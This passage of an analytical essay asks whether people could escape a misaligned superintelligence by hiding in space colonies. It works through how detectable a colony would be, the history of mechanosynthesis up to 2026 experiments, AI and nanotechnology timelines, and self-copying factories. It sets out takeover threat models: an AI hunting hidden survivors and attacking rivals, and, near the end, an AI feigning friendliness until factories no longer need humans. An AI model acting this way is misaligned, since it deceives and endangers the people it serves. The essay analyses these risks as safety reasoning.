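| Distance from the habitat | Power per square metre | Photons reaching one square metre |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to the Sun | 3.6 × 10^-18 watts | About 320 per second |
| Neptune to the Sun | 4.0 × 10^-21 watts | One every 3 seconds |
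| 1 light-year | 8.9 × 10^-28 watts | One every 5 months |
| 4.2 light-years | 5.0 × 10^-29 watts | One every 7 years |

Even human astronomers could find a habitat like this if it stayed among the planets. They have used the James Webb Space Telescope to find asteroids about ten metres across between Mars and Jupiter. If the habitat were a light-year away, a telescope with a ten-metre mirror would collect about one photon from it every two days, too few to distinguish from the glow of dust and of the telescope itself. But a superintelligence could build telescopes with the combined area of a mirror 1,000 km wide, which would collect about 60,000 photons per second at the same distance. It would still have to search the sky to find the habitat.

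The travellers could make the heat less conspicuous against the cold dust between the stars by spreading it over a shell at 30 K, but the shell would need 10,000 times the area, which is a sphere about 2.6 km across. They could also put a cold shield on the side facing Earth and let the heat out on the other side, which would work until the AI also had a telescope on that side.

The AI might find them through records before it detected their heat. A coasting ship travels in a nearly straight line at a steady speed, so the AI could use a good measurement of its departure to predict its position for centuries. If an old sky survey gave the ship's direction to within one arcsecond, or 1/3,600 of a degree, the AI would know its sideways position at a distance of one light-year to within 46 million km, about a third of the distance from Earth to the Sun. The group would also leave behind ship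 designs, orders for enormous amounts of feedstock, and people who remembered them. They could delete their own files, but probably not every copy.

### Travelling fast or staying dark

A fast ship is harder to hide. A 1,000-tonne ship that reaches a tenth of the speed of light in 35 days gains energy at an average rate of about 150 terawatts, 150 million times the habitat's power. If 1% of that leaked as heat, the launch would be visible from about 1,200 times as far away as the habitat. Stopping at the nearest star would take a similar burn 42 years later, when an AI might already be watching.

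A fast ship glows even with its engine off and its crew asleep, because the gas in space heats its front. At 0.1c, gas with one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre would heat it with about 22 watts per square metre. The heating is proportional to the cube of the speed, so at 0.001c it would be a million times weaker. The launch would take one ten-thousandth as much energy. But the slower ship would need 4,200 years to reach the nearest star, and after ten years it would be only about 20 times as far from the Sun as Neptune.

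A slow, small, dormant craft would be the hardest to find. If it carried uploads that weren't running, it might need only about a watt, and the same telescope would have to be a thousand times closer to see it than to see the one-megawatt habitat. It could drift among the icy bodies at the edge of the Solar System. Musk's archive would be easy to hide in the same way, but somebody would have to survive to read it. Uploads could in principle restart themselves, but they would have very little information for judging when it was safe, and the craft would give off more heat as soon as they were running.

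The travellers would have to choose between moving fast and staying hard to detect before they knew what kind of AI was coming. Speed is the better choice if the AI already knows where they are, while staying hard to detect is better if it is not looking very hard.

### What a surviving remnant would be worth

A hidden colony would prevent human extinction, but the result might still be an existential catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition also covers a permanent and drastic loss of potential. In what he called a "crunch", human life continues in some form but can never develop much further. People who could never safely leave a dark habitat would fit that description.

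Hiding would limit the colony's growth because more people and machines give off more heat. If the colony had 1,000 people at a time and each lived for 100 years, it would take 800 million years for as many people to have lived there as are alive on Earth today. Redwood Research similarly argues that survivors of a takeover on Earth would have lost control of nearly everything beyond their own survival. The loss might not be permanent if the AI eventually broke down or stopped expanding. But the colony would have to outlast it, and by then the AI might have used up much of what was within reach.

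The AI would also be an intelligence from Earth, so how much is lost depends partly on whether its own future has any value. Musk argued about this with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, at a party in 2013. Page said that machines surpassing humans would just be the next stage of evolution, and that consciousness in a machine could be as valuable as in a person. Musk disagreed and, according to Isaacson, said he was "pro-human". By October 2026 he had moved some way towards Page's view. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now thought humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, although he was still worried about safety. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one.) Almost everything of value would be lost if the AI only turned planets into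 calculating machines, as in Bostrom's example, but less would be lost if it had a rich life of its own.

The colony could be worth far more if it grew openly and built an aligned superintelligence before the first AI's probes arrived. The colonists might then keep a quarter of the distant universe, as in the earlier example. But growing this way would give the first AI its strongest reason to attack, and the colonists could remove that reason only by giving up most of that future.

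## Which technology is arriving first, to December 2026

A colony can hide, grow or build its own AI only if its founders leave before a superintelligence exists, so nanofactories have to come first. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date for nanotechnology, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed it would arrive by 2010 at the latest. In the mailing-list debate that July, he used 2015 as the date for nanotechnology and 2020 for AI above the human level. By October 2026 neither technology had arrived, but AI was much closer.

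J. Storrs Hall predicted the order better. In an article for the Foresight Institute around 2009, he guessed that real AI was about a decade away and real nanotechnology a decade after that, or about 2019 and 2029. He thought the two fields had similar histories, in which an ambitious idea attracted people who cared more about the funding, and most researchers then worked on what they could deliver soon. He expected both fields to succeed eventually because someone would try every approach. His date for AI was too early, and his date for nanotechnology now looks too early as well.

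Freitas and Merkle had a more detailed plan. In the early 2000s they started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which aimed to show that a tool could place atoms on diamond, then build complicated structures under computer control, then run many tools in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish everything except the factory by 2023 and to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. In 2013 Robin Hanson guessed that the technology was 100 to 300 years away.

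### Whether a tool can put an atom down

The best-known argument about whether such machines could work was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize. In a 2001 article in Scientific American, Smalley objected that a chemical reaction depends on many neighbouring atoms, so an assembler would need a manipulator for each of them, and the manipulators, also made of atoms, would not all fit. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which atoms would stick to the manipulators and the machine often couldn't release them in the right place.

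Drexler replied later that year with several colleagues, including Freitas, Merkle and Hall. They pointed out that many reactions involve only two reactants, so a machine can hold one still on a surface and bring the other to it on a single tool. They accepted that sticking would be a problem in some reactions but denied that it had to be a problem in all of them. Their best example was the ribosome, the part of a living cell that builds proteins by joining small molecules in a programmed order. Ribosomes could not work if fat and sticky fingers were fundamental obstacles.

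They also disagreed about speed. Smalley assumed that an assembler would place a billion atoms per second. At that rate, a single machine would need about 19 million years to place the 6 × 10^23 atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Drexler's rate was a thousand times lower, because a faster machine would overheat, so the same job would take 19 billion years. Both men therefore understood that assemblers would be useless unless people could make enormous numbers of them.

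The exchange ended in December 2003 in *Chemical & Engineering News*. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced their letters. Smalley now agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he wrote that enzymes work in water and that living things cannot make steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water. He said they would bring carefully chosen reactants together in a controlled way, a million times per second, as reliably as a computer's switches. Smalley thought that pushing two molecules together would usually produce the wrong product.

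Much of this depends on which bond breaks when a tool places an atom. The tool has to bond the atom to the surface and then pull away. The atom stays on the surface if its bond to the tool breaks first, and otherwise it leaves with the tool. Neither man had an experiment that could show which would happen.

### Why diamond was so difficult

Researchers at IBM had already arranged single xenon atoms into the company's initials in 1990, using a scanning tunnelling microscope. This kind of microscope holds a sharp tip close to a surface and measures the tiny electric current between them. But the xenon atoms lay loosely on metal, and sliding atoms across a surface is much easier than bonding them into a solid object.

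Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with diamond because it is strong and stiff. In one of their group's calculations, a small cage of carbon atoms with germanium at two of its corners carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface. The pair bonded to the surface easily, releasing about 3 electronvolts (most chemical bonds take a few electronvolts to break). Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, and the pair tended to come away with it. In simulated trials, the germanium tool failed four times out of five and a silicon version failed every time. This closely resembled the problem Smalley called "sticky fingers", although the germanium tool worked reliably in a later simulation by the group. The tools could also react with each other, which would be a problem in a factory that packed many of them together.

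The physicist Philip Moriarty, who had criticised the idea in 2004, agreed to test it at the University of Nottingham. His group started in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few poor images. If a microscope's tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often repair it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there, and move it back. They switched to silicon, where they used mechanical force to flip a switch a few atoms wide.

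In 2023, a computational physicist who reviewed this history concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty said around the same time that nobody had yet built even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with this kind of microscope.

The review was partly a response to Yudkowsky, who had written that a superintelligence might kill everyone with "diamondoid bacteria". Yudkowsky replied that he now preferred to say "covalently bonded", because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knew how to build diamond atom by atom. The physicist objected that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, and that a machine that assembles things often needs weak bonds so it can let go. Another participant defended diamond, arguing that stiff parts can repeat an operation exactly. Softer machines would work more like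 cells, in which any step might fail and other machines have to repair or recycle the results. That would probably make a nanofactory harder to design, even if its parts were easier to make.

### Carbon on silicon in 2026

Three years later, the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies did much of what Moriarty had said nobody could yet do. The company grew out of an earlier firm, Nanofactory Corporation, and Freitas and Merkle have co-authored its papers. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on silicon and then building on top of them. "Mechanosynthesis" means making chemical bonds by moving molecules into position.

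The researchers inverted the usual microscope arrangement. Their tools were molecules standing upright on a silicon surface, each carrying a pair of carbon atoms capped with an iodine atom. They built on the underside of a flat silicon chip held above the tools. A layer of hydrogen kept the chip from reacting. They used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, which left two reactive silicon atoms, and they removed the iodine cap from one tool. With the voltage off, they brought the chip and the tool together repeatedly, moving 50 trillionths of a metre closer each time, until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon pair usually stayed on it. The work took place at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

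| Step | Successes | Yield | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair into a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair too | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

The product of the four yields is about 70%, which is the chance of making the eight-atom structure without a mistake. The largest pattern was an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. If each pair had a 93% chance of success, a pattern of that size would come out right on the first attempt a little over half the time.

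These results are strong evidence against Smalley's general claim. A single molecular tool, working without water or an enzyme, put carbon where the researchers wanted it and released it. The results also show how hard such transfers are to predict. The carbon's calculated bond strength was 5.200 electronvolts to the tool and 5.139 to the chip. If anything, the carbon should have stayed on the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the chip.

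The preparation of the surface also mattered. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without hydrogen, and it donated carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts (54%). Often it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They could aim for a particular arrangement over only about five steps before errors ruined it. They then made a different tool to remove silicon, mainly by replacing the germanium atom with carbon. It worked in all 163 attempts, including 100 at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, though that record is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. They used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten atoms and to remove stray atoms left by an earlier step.

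A biography of one of the company's principal scientists in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* credits the company with the first experiments of this kind to add carbon and to remove hydrogen, carbon and silicon. The claim holds only if such experiments are defined fairly narrowly, because a Japanese group had moved single silicon atoms by mechanical force in 2003, and Cowie and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by others that transferred single gold atoms. Building upwards from a carbon structure already in place does seem new. Both papers were preprints, and Blue and colleagues say they have filed patents and their data are not public. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) welcomed the result but noted that it falls short of a molecular assembler.

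### How far this is from a nanofactory

Drexler's assembler of 1986 would have contained under 150 million atoms. Placing 150 million atoms two at a time takes 75 million steps. If each step works with probability y, the chance that n steps all work is

P = y^n

An even chance of completing 75 million steps without an error requires a failure rate of about one in 108 million per step. The 2026 failure rate for placing a single carbon pair was about one in 15, roughly seven million times too high. The real requirement is probably looser, because a good design could tolerate some errors and a good process could correct others, but it would still be far beyond anything the company has reported.

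Building the assembler at one carbon pair per second would take nearly two and a half years. The actual procedure is much slower, because the researchers stop to take an image after each small advance. Running many tools in parallel, as the Nanofactory Collaboration had planned, would help, but thousands of tools would have to work without anyone examining each result.

The largest gap is that the apparatus cannot copy itself. It cannot make its own tools, silicon chips or refrigerator. This matters more for the hedge than the yields do. Each tool molecule supplies its carbon once, then the researchers move to a fresh one, and chemists make all of these molecules by ordinary methods. Under the collaboration's own plan, the 2026 experiments complete something like the first stage, on silicon instead of diamond, and begin the next.

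Drexler suggested starting with biology. According to Open Philanthropy, he would first make devices that guide the bonding of proteins or similar building blocks. These would make better devices, and eventually factories that work in dry conditions and produce hard materials. Researchers have made progress on the early steps. They can fold DNA into boxes, flasks and other shapes, and one group used a DNA device against tumours in mice. AlphaFold, an AI program from DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins well enough to make designing new ones much easier.

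None of this is close to a nanofactory either. Open Philanthropy did not count folded DNA or scanning microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because neither can make large objects to a programmed design. Cells copy themselves very well, and a ribosome makes a mistake only about once in several thousand steps, but their products are soft and wet. Someone would have to find a way to get from those products to stiff machines. The physicist who reviewed the field in 2023 doubted that a tool held by a wobbling protein would work better than one on a computer-controlled microscope.

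### Where AI stands

AI has advanced much faster than nanotechnology. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about the most its tasks can measure reliably.

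AI has also begun to do some of the work of improving AI. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings made by the company's own models, so it deserves some caution. But in an independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results.

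Published timelines for advanced AI differ by decades. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert estimate of 2050 for AI that outperforms most top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, assuming it arrives this century. The kind of superintelligence the hedge is meant to guard against would come later still, though perhaps not much later if AI were already doing the research.

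Advanced nanotechnology looks likely to arrive after AI, even on the cautious forecast for AI. One researcher who had studied nanotechnology guessed in 2022 that an advanced form would arrive around 2110 if it was possible, and he put the chance that it was possible at between 20% and 70%. He called these numbers very unstable. He also said that surprisingly quick progress with scanning microscopes was one way he could be wrong, and the 2026 experiments are a modest example of such progress. They might justify making his date some years earlier, but it would have to be about 60 years earlier to beat even the slow forecast for AI.

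The same researcher gave nanotechnology a 4–5% chance of arriving by 2040. About 1–2% was for worlds in which it came before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The rest was for worlds in which AI came first and then helped:

16% × 50% × 40% = 3.2%

The 16% is his chance of transformative AI by 2040, the 50% is the chance that nanotechnology is possible, and the 40% is the chance that people and AI then develop it before 2040. Someone who now puts the chance of transformative AI at 50% would get 10% by multiplying the three. Faster progress in AI therefore makes early nanotechnology more likely, but only in cases where transformative AI arrives first.

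### If AI designs the nanofactory

People also disagree about how quickly AI could develop nanotechnology. One participant in the 2023 discussion expected a million superintelligences to exist by 2030 and gave roughly even odds that they could produce something like a powerful nanofactory. He argued that people tend to judge what is possible by the research capacity they are used to. For example, an engineer in 1600 would have correctly thought that flying machines and moving pictures were hopelessly difficult for engineers of the time.

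The physicist replied that simulations and laboratory work would limit progress more than ideas would. Accurate molecular simulations can take days or weeks and still rely on approximations. People have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An automated laboratory could do more of this, but building one might take over a year, and the AI would have to build it without nanotechnology.

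The 2026 experiments give each of them some support. No one could tell by calculation alone whether the carbon would stay on the chip, so even a very clever designer would have had to try it. But a few hundred attempts were enough to find out, and an AI with a thousand such microscopes could make that many very quickly.

The outcome of this dispute does little to support the case for the hedge. If a superintelligence invents nanofactories, they will come too late to help people escape from it. A misaligned AI would have no reason to provide a safe ship, and people would not need to flee an aligned one.

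In a middle case, an AI well short of superintelligence designs the nanofactory, and nanofactories could still come first. Dan Fabulich claimed in 2000 that nanotechnology would need AI to be useful, which may be true even if the AI isn't superhuman. But superintelligence would probably come soon after an AI that could solve a problem chemists have failed to solve for decades. Suppose such an AI appears in 2032 and a superintelligence in 2034. If the first working nanofactory takes 18 months, the travellers have six months to design, build and test their ships, and some other group can spend those six months making nanocomputers.

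### Narrow tools that speed up nanotechnology

A supporter of the hedge could hope for AI that is good at chemistry and little else, and such tools exist. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that moves individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Moriarty has suggested using machine learning to read microscope images, restore damaged tips and position atoms. Design software dates back at least to the 1990s, when Hall wrote a program that designed computer processors from a description of what they should do. He noted that by the time of his forecast people no longer thought of such programs as AI.

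The benefit depends on how much of the work these tools can do. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, a project that would have taken T years takes

T × [(1 − f) + f/s]

The table applies this to the 2023 estimate of 60 years, with s set at 10.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up tenfold | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 years |
| 80% | 17 years |
| 95% | 9 years |

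The work that AI speeds up least soon limits the pace of the whole project. Even if AI did half of the work instantly, the project would still take 30 years. The other half includes preparing clean surfaces, synthesising new tool molecules and cooling equipment to a few degrees above absolute zero. Software helps least with these tasks, at least until robots can do them.

The scenario in the bottom row isn't absurd, and it would be quick enough to matter. But AI research can use similar tools, and most of it is done on computers, without the delays of working with vacuum chambers. A general speed-up therefore favours AI. Narrow tools would change the order only if they improved while general AI development slowed or stopped.

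### A pause long enough for nanotechnology

A treaty could allow nanotechnology to arrive before superintelligence. The agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025, for example, would stop work towards superintelligence but still allow smaller AI systems. If nanofactories took 17 years to develop with the help of narrow AI tools, they would arrive three years before the end of a 20-year halt. Without those tools, 40 years of work would remain when the halt ended.

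A ban on AI is the most plausible way for nanotechnology to come first, but this route is unstable. Nanofactories would undermine the ban, so governments that had stopped AI would have a strong reason to stop nanofactories too, or to keep the few that existed under guard. The hedge requires governments to enforce the ban for two decades and then place few controls on nanofactories, the machines most likely to end it.

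If restrictions on nanofactories were loose, the three-year estimate for the gap would probably be too long, because the ban would start to fail as soon as nanofactories spread. If the restrictions were strict, a private group could not use a nanofactory to leave. A government could still build its own ships, but would probably see less need for them while the ban was working.

### Self-copying factories without nanotechnology

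The travellers need a factory that can make all its own parts, and it doesn't have to work with single atoms. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, an essay about how an AI could replace human industry, argues that ordinary robotic factories would have much the same effect as nanotechnology. It cites Carl Feynman's estimate that a set of robots and machine tools could copy itself in about five weeks.

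Doubling every five weeks would be fast enough. The self-copying factory that Freitas designed in 1980 would have weighed 500 tonnes, and 11 doublings over 55 weeks would turn that into about a billion kilograms.

A commenter who had considered machine shops in detail was much less optimistic. He guessed that a shop would need around five years to copy its own equipment, and even then could not make its electronics, high-speed steel, diamond powder or perhaps its bearings. Mining and forestry machines would slow it further because they have so many parts. At five years per doubling, the 11 doublings would take 55 years. He added that real machine shops buy most of what they need because the world economy makes it faster than they could. He therefore expected a long period in which factories can copy most of themselves but still need supplies. Hanson made the same objection to nanofactories.

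Another commenter thought biology offered a faster route. Small animals can double their numbers in one to three days on little more than air and simple food, so an AI might grow large living robots and control them by radio. Someone replied that animals that multiply that quickly, such as fruit flies, cannot do skilled work, and that merging millions of them into something larger would produce a lot of waste heat. Nobody has a design for such robots, and inventing them might be as hard as inventing nanofactories.

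Ordinary robotic factories have two advantages over nanofactories as a hedge. They need no new chemistry, so they could plausibly exist decades earlier. They would also speed up AI less, because they would make ordinary chips in ordinary chip plants, and those chips could not run a superintelligence on 10 watts. However, the owner of a factory that doubled every five weeks would still have a great many chip plants and power stations within a few years.

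Their weakness is that they have to do every job in an industrial economy without people, including repairs and jobs that nobody planned for. That takes AI with broad practical skill, as Billy Brown pointed out in 1999 about the Mars colony. It might not take a superintelligence, so this route still offers some chance of leaving in time. But the passengers would depend on that AI for their air and spare parts. One commenter on the essay expected that an AI that needed robotic factories would seem friendly and helpful until the factories could run without humans, and only then show what it wanted. The travellers might not discover this until they were on the ship.
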